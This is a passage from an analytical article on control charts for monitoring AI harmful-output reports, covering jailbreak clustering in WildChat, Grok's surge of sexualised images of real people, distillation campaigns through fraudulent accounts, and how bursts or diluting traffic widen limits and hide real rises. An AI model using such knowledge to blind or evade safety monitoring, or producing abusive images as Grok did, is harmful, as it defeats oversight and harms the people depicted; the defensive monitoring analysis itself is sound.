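However, one user's attempts probably don't succeed or fail independently. If each user's attempts all succeeded or all failed, D would be 12.2. This is higher than the figure for attempts because prompt B, whose users made few attempts each, mostly failed and so would contribute little to the total.

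The difference matters more when success is rare. In the version of the example service that receives 10,000 recognisable jailbreak attempts a day, 1% of attempts succeed, giving 100 of the 320 daily reports. Suppose the attempts cluster as they did in WildChat and the other 220 reports are independent. If each attempt succeeds or fails independently, D for all reports is 1.03, and the false-alarm rate stays at about 0.3%. If each user's attempts succeed or fail together, D is 4.1, and the chart gives a false alarm on about 14% of days.

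The truth is presumably somewhere between the two, because a jailbreak that has worked once often but not always works again. A company could measure this from its own logs by checking how often a user's second attempt succeeds after the first has succeeded.

WildChat isn't a good guide to the share of harmful outputs that come from copied prompts. The two classifiers flagged 6.58% of the model's answers, or about 174,000, and the seven prompts account for only 3% of those. D for the total would be just 1.2 if all the other flagged answers were independent, but many of them must have come from long conversations on the same theme. The 3% also excludes less popular copied prompts.

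The classifiers also often disagreed. Only 2.50% of answers were flagged by both, so a chart that required agreement would have had well under half as many reports. The service was free and needed no account, and nearly nine in ten of the user messages that OpenAI's classifier flagged were sexual. A company that sells a coding assistant would have different users with different aims.

The logs illustrate the difference between a change in the model and a change in its users. In April and May 2023, answers were toxic more often than user messages were. The share of toxic answers then fell sharply, and Zhao and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to an update that OpenAI released on 27 June.

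*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) compared successive months of the same data using Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and is 0 when neither month tends to have higher values. The delta for toxicity in the model's answers was −0.217 in June 2023 and close to 0 in most other months. The delta for toxicity in users' messages averaged −0.04 over the whole period. The model was complying less with much the same requests.

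The update would also have changed D. If the success rate fell from 60% to 20% and users kept trying as before, D for successful attempts would drop from 6.9 to 3.0 under the independence assumption. Limits based on the old D would then be too wide.

### How one prompt replaces another

In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled about 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless queries dated from February to December 2023. In their data, one shared prompt after another spreads until it dominates the daily samples, and then the next one replaces it.

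However, about 3,000 of these jailbreaks are simulated. They come from archived copies of JailbreakChat, a website where people posted prompts and voted on whether they worked. For each day, the researchers drew ten prompts at random from the 76 recovered. Half of the draws imitated novices by favouring prompts with more net votes, and the other half imitated experienced users by favouring prompts that were gaining votes quickly.

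With ten simulated jailbreaks every day, the daily count has no variance. The series therefore shows how the mix of prompts may have changed, but not how many people used them. It also doesn't show how quickly a new prompt catches on, because the researchers treated the day a prompt had the most votes as its first day and dropped the earlier votes.

Votes also may not reliably predict reports. In WildChat, prompt B had the most users, at 41%, but the lowest success rate, so it would have produced only about 7% of the harmful outputs. If its users had all switched to prompt C and made the same number of attempts, their harmful outputs would have more than quadrupled. A company could see such a jump without more people attacking its model.

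Piet and colleagues built their dataset to test detectors, and their results are also relevant to the chart. A detector trained on the first month of data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. A version they retrained weekly on its own past labels missed only 0.3%, at a setting that wrongly flagged one harmless query in a thousand.

Missed jailbreaks are unlikely to be spread evenly, because a detector that doesn't recognise a new prompt will tend to miss every copy of it. If they were spread evenly, missing an extra 5% would hardly affect a chart. But if retraining on Sunday fixes the detector, Monday's count will include a campaign it missed the week before, and the chart may date the start of that campaign wrongly.

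### The surge in Grok's images

The largest burst of harmful outputs on record involved no jailbreak. Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, where people can ask it to alter photographs. According to AFP's *Musk's Grok created three million sexualized images, research says* (2026), xAI had recently added a feature for editing pictures of real people with simple text requests. On 31 December 2025 Musk posted a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini, and a great many users then asked Grok to undress women and children in photographs.

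For *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) obtained image counts from an analytics company that collects posts on X. Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before Musk's post and more than 4.4 million in the nine days that began with it, a 14-fold increase. If people had requested images independently and at a steady rate, the standard deviation of a nine-day total would have been 558, or about 0.2% of the first total.

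Estimates of the sexualised share vary widely. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to examine 525,000 images from the first week of January and checked some of the results by hand. Their conservative estimate, which covers only images of women, was 41%, or 1.8 million. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put the share at 65%, or about three million, counting men, women and children. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the underlying count as 12,995 of 20,000 randomly sampled images. TechSpot reported another researcher's estimate of 85%.

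These differences must come from the definitions and methods, because the sampling error for a random sample of 20,000 is less than one percentage point. The Center, for example, counted anyone shown in underwear or swimwear. Its estimate for children is less certain because it depends on only 101 images, which the Center scaled up to about 23,000. A 95% Poisson interval would run from about 19,000 to 28,000, before allowing for mistakes in judging age.

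Events this common can't follow a Poisson distribution, which requires each image to have only a small chance of being sexualised. If each had an independent 65% chance, the number of sexualised images among a fixed total would be binomial, with a variance of 35% of the mean (D = 0.35), and Poisson limits would be 1.7 times as wide as they should be. At 41%, D would be 0.59. A p-chart, the version for proportions, would correct the limits for this, but neither it nor the u-chart allows for people imitating each other.

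A more serious problem here is that a chart of the rate per image can hide a rise in the number of harmful images. Suppose the sexualised share was 41% in both nine-day periods. The number of sexualised images would have risen fourteenfold, from about 128,000 to 1.8 million, while the plotted rate stayed at 410,000 per million images. Even if the share had doubled from 20%, the chart would have shown only that doubling, while the number of sexualised images rose about 29-fold.

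In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud (2026) found that 53% of 20,000 images from 25 December to 1 January showed people in minimal attire. That period includes the first two days of the surge, and no one seems to have measured the share separately for the days before it.

An engineer can divide by the number of images to check whether Grok has become more likely to produce a sexualised picture when someone requests an image, but that rate is useless for measuring how many people the pictures harm. To measure that, the company would have to track the number of sexualised pictures, or divide it by something that didn't surge along with the requests, such as the number of people with X accounts.

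The 20,000 images in Bouchaud's collection came from 8,500 users, an average of 2.4 each. Bouchaud doesn't present the collection as exhaustive. Judging by its usual output before the surge, Grok probably made over 200,000 images in those eight days, so the collection probably contains less than a tenth of them. If it is a random sample, it is missing most of each user's images, and D for images grouped by user must exceed 14 over the eight days. But if the images came from a few busy threads, repeat users would be over-represented.

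### Fake accounts and copying campaigns

Anthropic's experience suggests that counting accounts instead of reports would often fail to solve the clustering problem, because one group can control many accounts. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) describes three Chinese AI companies that used Claude's answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. They made over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In one case, a single proxy network, which resells access to AI models, ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

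These were copying campaigns, not jailbreak campaigns. Most requests concerned coding, reasoning and software tool use, and a classifier looking for dangerous content would find little wrong with the answers. But the campaigns show how badly a count of accounts can mislead. Each account made about 700 exchanges on average. When exchanges are grouped by company, a randomly chosen exchange belongs, on average, to a campaign of about 11 million, because MiniMax alone made 13 million.

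Accounts can also fail to be independent in subtler ways. Anthropic noticed that accounts used by DeepSeek had identical traffic patterns, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. Fluctuations in such accounts would not cancel out as they do among unconnected users.

Grouping by account can also put unrelated users, such as an attacker and a paying customer, in the same cluster. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, describes an account that looked like one user but was a relay for more than a dozen unrelated customers. In another case, an attacker used stolen access keys, so that the malicious requests mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners.

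The September report also gives sizes and dates for five copying campaigns. All the totals are minimums.

| Company | Exchanges | Period in 2026 | Average a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 million | May to July | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | 23 million | May to July | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| Zhipu | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
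| Xiaomi | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

Alibaba's traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day, less than twice its average, so the campaign resembled a three-month change in the level of traffic more than a burst. When Anthropic banned one group of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its requests to a second group, so a chart of total traffic might have shown only a brief dip.

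The largest campaign accounts for about 80% of the exchanges in the table, and MiniMax had a similar share in February. The size of the largest campaign also grew more than elevenfold between the two reports. One would expect this if campaign sizes had such a heavy tail that D kept growing with the amount of data. But eight campaigns are far too few to establish that, and the companies may have become more ambitious or Anthropic better at finding campaigns. In either case, a limit on campaign size based on February's figures would have been much too low by July.

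### Attack traffic in the denominator

Copying campaigns affect a chart of harmful outputs mainly by adding queries. Suppose a campaign sends the example service 10 million extra harmless queries in a day. The usual 320 reports now come from 90 million queries, so the rate falls from 4.0 to about 3.6 per million even though ordinary users are no safer.

The control limits also narrow because the chart counts the extra queries as exposure. At 90 million queries the expected count is 360 reports, and the lower limit is about 303. The next table assumes a baseline with no such traffic, and its last column gives the chance of an alarm on a day when the rate among ordinary users has risen by 20%.

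| Extra harmless queries | Usual rate (per million) | Days with a false sign of improvement | Chance of detecting a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 0.1% | 70% |
| 3 million | 3.9 | 0.8% | 45% |
| 10 million | 3.6 | 18% | 5% |

The middle row matches Alibaba's peak, so a campaign of that size could noticeably weaken the chart of a service with 80 million queries a day. Anthropic doesn't publish its total traffic, so outsiders can't tell how large the effect was there.

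If the campaign lasts long enough to enter the baseline, the chart will produce false alarms after it ends. With a baseline rate of 3.56 per million, the upper limit on a normal day of 80 million queries would be about 335 reports. Once the company had banned the fraudulent accounts, it would still get its usual 320 reports a day, and about 19% of days would exceed the limit, wrongly suggesting that safety had declined.

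The operators sometimes make their traffic hard to remove. According to Anthropic, the network with 20,000 accounts mixed its copying requests with requests from unrelated customers. The extra queries can also add harmful outputs. Anthropic found that Moonshot had secretly forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude over ten days and shown them Claude's answers. Those customers were asking whatever they would normally ask a chatbot, so some of their requests would produce harmful outputs.

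A chart of reports per user is less sensitive to this kind of dilution. If the example service has 10 million daily users, 20,000 fake accounts add only 0.2% to the denominator, however many queries they send. A sudden gap between the rate per query and the rate per user would suggest that a few accounts were sending a lot of traffic.

Campaigns can also distort comparisons between models. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. Suppose the example service releases a model that is as safe as the old one, with 4 reports per million ordinary queries. On its first day, the model receives 10 million ordinary queries and 5 million from a copying campaign that produces no reports. The 40 reports from ordinary queries are divided by 15 million queries, giving a rate of 2.7 per million, and the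 company might conclude that the new model is a third safer.

### What company threat reports leave out

AI companies regularly publish reports on misuse they have caught, but few of the cases involve jailbreaks whose size is given. The September report has a near example. An AI company that wanted Claude's reasoning, which Anthropic normally hides, sent over 12,000 test requests, each with a different technique. Most failed, and the company then launched a larger attack using the techniques that had worked.

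A campaign of this kind would hardly register on a chart of harmful outputs in its first phase, because nearly every attempt fails. In the second phase most attempts succeed, though the model hasn't changed. If the company counted refused attempts, the 12,000 failures would provide an earlier warning. Anthropic doesn't give the number of successes or the dates of the two phases, so we can't calculate a cluster size or the length of the warning.

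The size and dates of another campaign are known, but it is hard to say how many reports it would have produced. A studio in China used Claude to run more than 4,700 fake personas on dating apps, which sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people in two weeks of April 2026. That is about 169,000 messages a day, over 500 times the example service's usual daily number of reports. But Claude's instructions looked like those of an ordinary companion app, and Anthropic says the deception wasn't visible in any single exchange. An automated classifier might have logged almost none of the messages, while an investigator who later discovered the scheme could have logged all 2.36 million at once.

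In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and recorded 13,873 actions, or about 17 per account. This average is not a reliable cluster size, because they extracted the actions from written summaries of each account's activity to classify the techniques that attackers used. An account that asked for the same kind of malicious code 500 times could have a lower total than one that asked once each for 20 different things. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify, which probably leaves out people who made one or two attempts and gave up.

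OpenAI's recent reports give fewer numbers. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that wrote posts about data centres and tariffs. It says that the models refused some requests to insult a Chinese dissident, but doesn't give the number of requests, refusals or accounts involved. *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) says that a network in Cambodia may have contacted hundreds of people, but doesn't give the number of accounts or messages. It dates OpenAI's action only to "earlier this year".

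The lack of detail is understandable, since these reports are meant to warn the public and other companies, and exact figures might help attackers learn what the company had missed. Google is a partial exception because it reported over 100,000 prompts in one attempt to copy the reasoning of its Gemini model. But this figure again counts queries from a copying campaign, and Google's systems detected the attack as it happened, so the figure is little help in estimating how many harmful outputs a successful jailbreak produces.

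The cases are also a biased sample. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it has found. Someone who makes five attempts in an evening won't appear in such a report, yet dozens of small clusters a day can cause more false alarms than an occasional large campaign. To estimate D, a company would need to count the confirmed harmful outputs from each campaign on each day of an ordinary month, including campaigns that produced only one. It could publish those counts without naming anyone or describing any prompts.

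## Widening the limits, as health care and industry have done

If harmful-output reports cluster as the jailbreak attempts in WildChat did, Poisson limits are too narrow. The simplest fix is to measure how much the counts vary and widen the limits to match. Hospitals and manufacturers have done this for about twenty years, mostly because their samples had grown so large that ordinary charts flagged nearly everything.

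Emergency departments in England are a clear case. *Prime Charts for Count Data with Very Large Subgroups*, a chapter of an online textbook, reprints 20 weeks of figures that Mohammed, Panesar, Laney and Wilson published in 2013. About 280,000 people a week went to a major emergency department, and staff saw 95.3% of them within four hours. The usual chart for proportions is the p-chart, whose standard error comes from the binomial distribution:

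$$\sqrt{\frac{\bar{p}(1-\bar{p})}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.953 \times 0.047}{280{,}000}} \approx 0.0004$$

The limits are therefore about 95.2% and 95.4%. The weekly figures only ranged from 94.6% to 96.2%, but 16 of the 20 weeks fall outside the limits and would have set off an alarm.

### How the u′ chart works

David Laney, a quality engineer, proposed a correction in 2002. The version for proportions is the p′ chart and the version for rates is the u′ chart. To build a u′ chart, the analyst does the following:

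1. Standardise each day's rate, which gives its distance from the average in Poisson standard errors: $z_i = (u_i - \bar{u})/\sqrt{\bar{u}/n_i}$.
2. Take the absolute difference between each $z$ and the one before it (the moving range), and average these differences.
3. Divide that average by 1.128 to get $\sigma_Z$. Two independent values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 differ by 1.128 on average, so $\sigma_Z$ is close to 1 if the counts are Poisson.
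4. Multiply the width of the ordinary limits by $\sigma_Z$:

$$\bar{u} \pm 3\,\sigma_Z\sqrt{\frac{\bar{u}}{n_i}}$$

If the days are independent, $\sigma_Z^2$ estimates D. For the emergency departments, $\sigma_Z$ is about 10.6 and D is therefore about 113, so binomial chance explains less than 1% of the variance. The p′ limits are 94.0% and 96.6%, and all 20 weeks are inside them. This is more believable than 16 alarms, but the wider limits make the chart less sensitive. In a typical week about 13,200 people waited more than four hours, and the new chart would raise an alarm only if some 3,600 more did.

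SPC for Excel (2020) works through a u′ chart of medication errors at a group of hospitals. The ordinary u-chart puts 10 of 25 weeks outside the limits. Widening the limits by a factor of $\sigma_Z = 4.25$ leaves only the seventh week outside, with 25.0 errors per thousand patients against an average of 9.6 and a limit of 24.3. That week is only just outside because its own high rate widened the limits. The jump up to it and the drop back down are the two largest moving ranges in the data, and without them $\sigma_Z$ would be about 3.5 and the limit 21.6. All 25 lower limits are below zero, so the chart could never signal an improvement.

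The correction is also large in ELFT's *P Chart Formula*, where a $\sigma_Z$ of 5.6 widens the limits from 46–49% to 39–56%. *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart* lists uses of Laney's charts outside hospitals, including microbes in pharmaceutical products, project schedules and the share of positive COVID-19 tests in Jordan.

Practitioners differ on when to use the correction. According to *Prime Charts*, Laney recommends it as a safe default because $\sigma_Z$ will be near 1 when the correction isn't needed. *Closing the Fluid Gap*, a hospital project on intravenous fluids, switched to a p′ chart only after a test found significantly more variation than the binomial distribution allows. A real change partway through the data would also produce a positive test, so the test should be run on a stretch of data with no known change.

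The default has a modest drawback because $\sigma_Z$ is an estimate. With 25 days of truly Poisson counts, it would typically be about 18% above or below its true value of 1. An estimate of 0.82 would give the example service about five false alarms a year instead of one, while an estimate of 1.18 would lower the chance of detecting a 20% rise on a given day from 70% to about 50%.

### Small clusters and single campaigns

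The u′ chart works as Laney intended when every day contains many small clusters. Suppose the example service's reports come in clusters whose sizes follow a geometric distribution with mean five, so that D is 9. Ordinary limits would give a false alarm on about a third of days. With $\sigma_Z$ at 3, the limits are 159 and 481 reports, and false alarms fall to about one a year. A 20% rise then takes nearly three weeks to detect on average, but most of that delay is unavoidable on a daily chart of reports because the counts vary so much.

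A single large campaign is different. Suppose the service sets its limits from 30 days of normal traffic, with about 320 independent reports a day, and a campaign adds 400 reports on one day in the middle. That day is about 22.4 standard errors above the others. Two of the 29 moving ranges are therefore about 22.4, while the other 27 average 1.128:

$$\sigma_Z = \frac{27 \times 1.128 + 2 \times 22.4}{29 \times 1.128} \approx 2.3$$

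The next table shows the effect on later monitoring at 80 million queries a day, with the centre line held at 4 reports per million.

| How the analyst sets the limits | Multiplier | Upper limit (reports) | Average wait to detect a 20% rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary u-chart | 1 | 374 | 1.4 days |
| u′, from moving ranges | 2.3 | 443 | 1.8 years |
| u′, from the standard deviation of $z$ | 4.1 | 542 | Practically never |
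| u′, after removing extreme moving ranges | 1 | 374 | 1.4 days |

With a multiplier of 2.3, a faulty model or filter that caused a 20% rise would produce about 43,000 extra reports before the chart raised an alarm. The chart would take about 11 days to detect a 30% rise. If the analyst also included the campaign day when calculating the centre line, which would then be 4.17 per million, the chart would take about 17 years to detect a 20% rise.

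The wider limits do little to help staff with campaigns either. Another 400-report campaign would still raise an alarm. A campaign of 100 reports would raise one only about 10% of the time, though the ordinary limits would catch it almost every time.

The standard-deviation version in the table is the formula Menssen and colleagues give for the adjusted u-chart. Laney's own article uses moving ranges, following Shewhart's rule that limits should reflect short-run variation. Two analysts could therefore both say they used Laney's method and have limits 100 reports apart.

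With moving ranges, the effect of a campaign depends on its place in the baseline, which has nothing to do with how variable the service is. If the 400 reports arrived on the last of the 30 days, there would be a jump up but no drop back, so $\sigma_Z$ would be 1.6 and the average wait about nine days. Two campaigns on consecutive days would raise $\sigma_Z$ no more than one does, but on nonconsecutive days they would raise it to 3.6.

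The last row of the table uses a screening rule that the software package qicharts2 applies by default. The rule removes any moving range more than about 3.27 times the average, then recalculates the average. In the example the cut-off is 8.5, so the rule removes both ranges of 22.4 and $\sigma_Z$ returns to 1. An analyst whose software doesn't do this should do it by hand. The rule fails if campaigns are common. With five separate campaign days in the 30, the average range would be so large that no range would exceed the cut-off, and $\sigma_Z$ would be about 7.5. Using the median of the moving ranges instead of the mean would work better, since only ten of the 29 ranges would involve a campaign.

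### Charts of individual values

Before Laney, the usual advice for overdispersed counts was to use an individuals chart, or XmR chart, which doesn't assume a Poisson distribution. The analyst plots each day's rate and sets the limits 2.66 average moving ranges either side of the mean, where 2.66 is 3 divided by 1.128. *Prime Charts* suggests drawing an individuals chart as a check on a u-chart. If the two sets of limits differ a lot, the counts probably aren't Poisson.

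An individuals chart has flat limits, so it can mislead when traffic varies. *The I′-chart* gives an example from a Danish clinic for children with diabetes, where an individuals chart of the patients' average blood-sugar measure raised an alarm in April 2020. The clinic saw far fewer children than usual that month, the first full month of the COVID-19 lockdown, and an average over fewer children varies more. The alarm disappeared once the limits allowed for the number of patients.

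The I′-chart, which made this correction, scales each moving range by the sizes of the two samples involved. For counts, its limits matched those of Laney's charts in every comparison. However, the simulations mostly used stable processes and similar sample sizes, and the only change they included was a lasting shift in the mean. Nobody has yet shown how the I′-chart performs on bursts.

SPC for Excel prefers the u′ chart to an individuals chart for its medication error data because, it reports, the individuals chart shows no weeks outside its limits. This appears to be a mistake, since its formula puts the upper limit at 23.9 errors per thousand patients and the seventh week had 25.0. The two methods agree on these data, as expected when the number of patients varies by no more than a factor of about two. When traffic is constant the methods are identical, so at the example service an individuals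 chart would lose as much sensitivity after a campaign as a u′ chart.

In *Hazardous Ideas About Charts for Individual Values*, Wheeler (2026) argues that the simpler chart does not need normally distributed data. Wheeler dropped beads through a board of pins, modified to give a skewed distribution, and drew ten charts of 25 values each, with one false alarm among the 250 values. After Wheeler moved the funnel to shift the average by two standard deviations, all ten charts detected the shift within ten more values.

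That is good evidence that moderate skew does little harm. But the beads stayed within about three standard deviations of their average, whereas the campaign day is 22 standard deviations away. Wheeler also requires the moving ranges to represent routine variation, and a baseline that includes a campaign doesn't meet that condition.

Wheeler also argues that false alarms hardly matter, because 23 of the 24 points outside the limits were real signals. That share depends on how often the process changes, and in the experiment 100 of the 350 values came after a shift. At a service where the model's failure rate changes twice a year, false alarms would make up a much larger share of the points outside the limits.

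### Random-effects and negative binomial limits

Laney's method multiplies the Poisson standard error by the same factor at every level of traffic. The main alternative adds a fixed amount of variance instead. It suits a rate that drifts from day to day, with a standard deviation of $\tau$ around the average. Statisticians call this a random-effects model, and its limits are

$$\bar{u} \pm 3\sqrt{\frac{\bar{u}}{n} + \tau^2}$$

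Mohammed and Laney (2006) put forward Laney's method in *Overdispersion in health care performance data*, replying to the statistician David Spiegelhalter, who had compared several remedies for overdispersion in health-care indicators and on balance preferred random effects. The two methods give different limits whenever traffic varies. Suppose the true rate at the example service moves by 10% from day to day, so $\tau$ is 0.4 per million, and the analyst estimates $\sigma_Z$ correctly from days of normal traffic.

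| Queries that day | Ordinary limits | u′ limits | Random-effects limits | Days with a false alarm under u′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 million | 3.15 to 4.85 | 2.26 to 5.74 | 2.53 to 5.47 | 0.04% |
| 80 million | 3.33 to 4.67 | 2.63 to 5.37 | 2.63 to 5.37 | 0.27% |
| 120 million | 3.45 to 4.55 | 2.88 to 5.12 | 2.68 to 5.32 | 1.1% |

The u′ limits are too wide on quiet days and too narrow on busy ones. Goedhart and Woodall make the same criticism of the p′ chart, according to *A Study on the Laney p′ Control Chart*. In *Monitoring proportions with two components of common cause variation* (2021), they propose limits for data in which both the rate and the sample size vary, and show how to extend them to counts.

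If small clusters caused the extra variance, though, D would be the same at every level of traffic. The u′ limits would then be right, and the random-effects limits would give a false alarm on about 1.1% of the quiet days. A company would need to measure how its D changes with traffic before choosing between the two. If traffic hardly varies, the choice makes no difference.

England's official indicator of hospital mortality has two kinds of limits, which flag very different numbers of hospital trusts, according to the statistics magazine Significance.

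Negative binomial limits use the same variance as the random-effects model but also allow for skew, which matters most when counts are small. The severe category has four expected reports a day. If its counts are negative binomial with a D of 3, the symmetrical u′ limit would put the alarm at 15 reports. The chance of reaching 15 on an ordinary day is 1.4%, or about five false alarms a year. Keeping that chance below 0.135% would require setting the alarm at 22. A doubling of the severe rate would then raise an alarm on only about 1.5% of days, so the chart would be nearly useless for the category that matters most.

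The standard software can also fail to fit a negative binomial distribution. It often did in Menssen and colleagues' simulations with very low counts and few patients, and in the worst case it succeeded for only 24.5% of the data sets. A category with one report every ten days and a short baseline could well have the same problem.

Menssen and colleagues recommend calibrated limits instead. The analyst fits a model to the baseline, uses it to simulate thousands of new baselines and new observations, and adjusts the upper and lower limits separately until each captures the intended share of the simulated observations. In overdispersed data, these limits came close to the intended coverage even with only five past groups. However, these were 95% limits, and three-standard-error limits depend much more on the far tail of the model.

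No smooth distribution works well when campaigns are rare and large. If the example service has a 400-report campaign every 20 days, it averages 340 reports a day and D is about 24. A negative binomial distribution with those values gives an upper limit of about 680. If the background rate then doubled to 640 reports a day, most days would still fall below that limit.

Another approach keeps the multiplier but reduces the effect of extreme values on it. Spiegelhalter applied an older technique, Winsorising, to hospital comparisons. It replaces the most extreme values with less extreme ones before the analyst estimates the extra variance. If the analyst Winsorised the top and bottom tenth of the 30 baseline days, the campaign day would count as an ordinary high day and the limits wouldn't widen. But Winsorising also shrinks ordinary variation. Without a further adjustment, a true D of up to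 about 1.5 would produce an estimate below 1, and the limits would stay too narrow.

### Absorbing the extra variation or investigating it

All these methods treat the extra variation as part of the normal process. Whether they should is a matter of dispute.

The disagreement comes from how Shewhart's charts separate chance from other causes. Zwetsloot and colleagues explain that the analyst should group the data so that an assignable cause shows up as differences between samples rather than within them. An ordinary u-chart follows this rule strictly. The u′ chart instead treats typical differences between days as routine, and Laney accepts that this changes what counts as a sensible grouping.

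Laney defends wider limits on the grounds that the Poisson assumption was never true of such data. The weather, for example, varies from day to day, and nobody can remove that variation. Mohammed and Laney consider the alarms that the ordinary limits produce inappropriate. In the emergency departments, a change of half a percentage point from one week to the next is well outside those limits, but it probably has no single cause that a manager could find.

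Wider limits can hide real differences. In *Mortality differences between ICUs that are regarded as ‘in control’*, Termorshuizen, Brinkman and colleagues (2026) looked for such differences in data on 759,498 admissions to 88 Dutch intensive care units between 2013 and 2023. For each unit and year, the national registry compares the number of deaths with the number expected from how ill the patients were. It uses limits meant to contain 99.8% of healthy units and widens them further for overdispersion. Only 12 of the 877 yearly results fell outside these limits, four of them for high mortality.

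The researchers then used the median odds ratio to measure the differences that remained among the units inside the limits. This measure compares two equally ill patients in two units picked at random, dividing the odds of death in the worse unit by the odds in the better one. The median odds ratio is the median result over many such pairs, and it would be 1 if the units were equally good.

| Results included | Median odds ratio | 95% interval |
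|---|---|---|
| Inside the narrow (95%) limits | 1.13 | 1.10 to 1.16 |
| Inside the widened 99.8% limits | 1.20 | 1.17 to 1.25 |
| All | 1.21 | 1.18 to 1.26 |

The widened limits therefore included nearly all of the systematic difference between units. Some units had high mortality year after year without the registry ever flagging them.

Termorshuizen and colleagues recommend looking at each unit's results over several years alongside the yearly chart, rather than going back to narrow limits. Even the 95% limits missed persistent differences, and a high figure doesn't prove poor care, because the adjustment for how ill patients are is imperfect. They also explain that registries prefer wide limits because a public label as an outlier can damage a hospital's reputation and lead to people losing their jobs.

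*Outlier identification and monitoring of institutional or clinician performance* leaves a similar uncertainty. It analysed national audit data from 41 hospitals, several of which were outliers before the correction. The estimated D was 4.39, and after the correction only one hospital did worse than expected and one better. The other outliers may have been false alarms, or the correction may have hidden real problems. We can't tell which from the size of D, because a few bad hospitals and a general spread between hospitals both increase it.

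Zwetsloot and colleagues accept individuals charts for counts when the variation between samples reflects only common causes and sampling error. The same condition makes sense for the u′ chart. At an AI company, some people will always retry a jailbreak a few times in one evening, and staff can't usefully investigate each of them, so it is reasonable to widen the limits for that variation. But a campaign of 400 reports has a cause that staff can find and block. Widening the limits for it would make the next campaign harder to detect, so it is better to remove campaigns from the baseline before calculating the limits.

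The reasons for caution in hospital registries also apply less strongly to a company's internal chart. A false alarm there takes up a few hours of staff time and doesn't publicly implicate anyone, so narrower limits are easier to justify.

### Trend reporting for medical devices

European medical device law leaves this choice to the manufacturer. Article 88 of Regulation 2017/745, as adopted in 2017, requires manufacturers to report statistically significant increases in the frequency or severity of non-serious incidents and expected side effects, if the increase could significantly affect the device's balance of benefits and risks. Serious incidents fall under a separate reporting duty.

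The article requires the manufacturer to compare the increase with the foreseeable frequency or severity of such incidents over a specified period, and to describe its statistical method and the observation period in its plan for monitoring the device after sale. It doesn't prescribe a chart, a distribution or a significance level, and it doesn't mention overdispersion.

Two manufacturers could therefore follow the rule and reach opposite conclusions from the same data. Suppose each expects 320 minor incidents in a period and records 400. With Poisson limits, the upper limit is 374 and the increase is significant. With a $\sigma_Z$ of 2.3 from a baseline that contained one burst, the upper limit is 443, so the manufacturer would not report the increase.

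An ordinary chatbot isn't a medical device, but an AI company could voluntarily follow the same practice. Stating the expected rate in advance would stop a campaign from raising the centre line. The company would also need to set its rule for estimating $\sigma_Z$ in advance, including which days it may exclude, or a campaign could still widen the limits.

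## Charting campaigns separately from background reports

With wider limits, a jailbreak campaign counts as ordinary variation. A company could instead work out which reports belong together, then keep separate charts for the number of campaigns, their sizes and the remaining background reports. If campaigns start independently, the ordinary Poisson limits work again for the chart of campaign numbers.

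### Grouping reports into campaigns

The analyst first needs a rule for linking two reports, based on evidence such as a shared account, signs of a shared operator (such as payment details or a network address), a shared prompt, and closeness in time. For example, a rule might link reports that come from the same account on the same day, from accounts with the same payment card, or from nearly identical prompts within a week. Reports connected by a chain of links form one group, so if report A is linked to B by a shared account, and B is linked to C by a shared prompt, all three belong to the same group.

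Suppose groups of ten or more reports go on a list of campaigns, and each smaller group stays on the background chart but counts as one. The cut-off of ten is arbitrary, but it keeps the list short enough for staff to read.

Counting each small group once makes the chart more sensitive, because variation in group size no longer adds noise. In the version of the example service with 64 groups a day, averaging five reports each, a u′ chart of reports takes nearly three weeks on average to detect a 20% rise in the number of groups. A chart of the number of groups, with limits of 40 and 88, takes about 11 days.

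But if the model becomes easier to exploit, the same users may each get more harmful outputs. The average group might grow from five reports to six while the number of groups stays at 64. The chart of groups would not show this change, but a chart of each day's average group size would detect it in about six days.

Nobody appears to have published a test of any rule for grouping AI reports. Counting the harm that one model causes across many separate deployments is also an open problem, according to Sidhu and colleagues.

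### What earthquake catalogues show about grouping rules

Seismologists have worked on the same problem for over 50 years. Many earthquake hazard estimates assume that independent earthquakes follow a Poisson process, but a large earthquake triggers aftershocks, which trigger more. Before estimating the rate, researchers therefore remove the triggered events, a step they call declustering.

The oldest rules draw a window in space and time around each large earthquake and remove the smaller ones inside it. Other rules link each earthquake to its most likely trigger. Zaliapin and Ben-Zion, in *Earthquake Declustering Using the Nearest-Neighbor Approach in Space-Time-Magnitude Domain*, measure how close an earthquake is to an earlier one by

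$$\eta = t \, r^{d} \, 10^{-wm}$$

where $t$ is the time between them, $r$ is the distance, $m$ is the magnitude of the earlier earthquake, and $d$ and $w$ are constants. The earlier earthquake with the smallest $\eta$ becomes the presumed trigger. A histogram of these smallest values usually has two humps, one for triggered events and one for independent events. For harmful-output reports, an analyst could multiply the time between two reports by a measure of how much their prompts differ, and check whether the histogram also has two humps.

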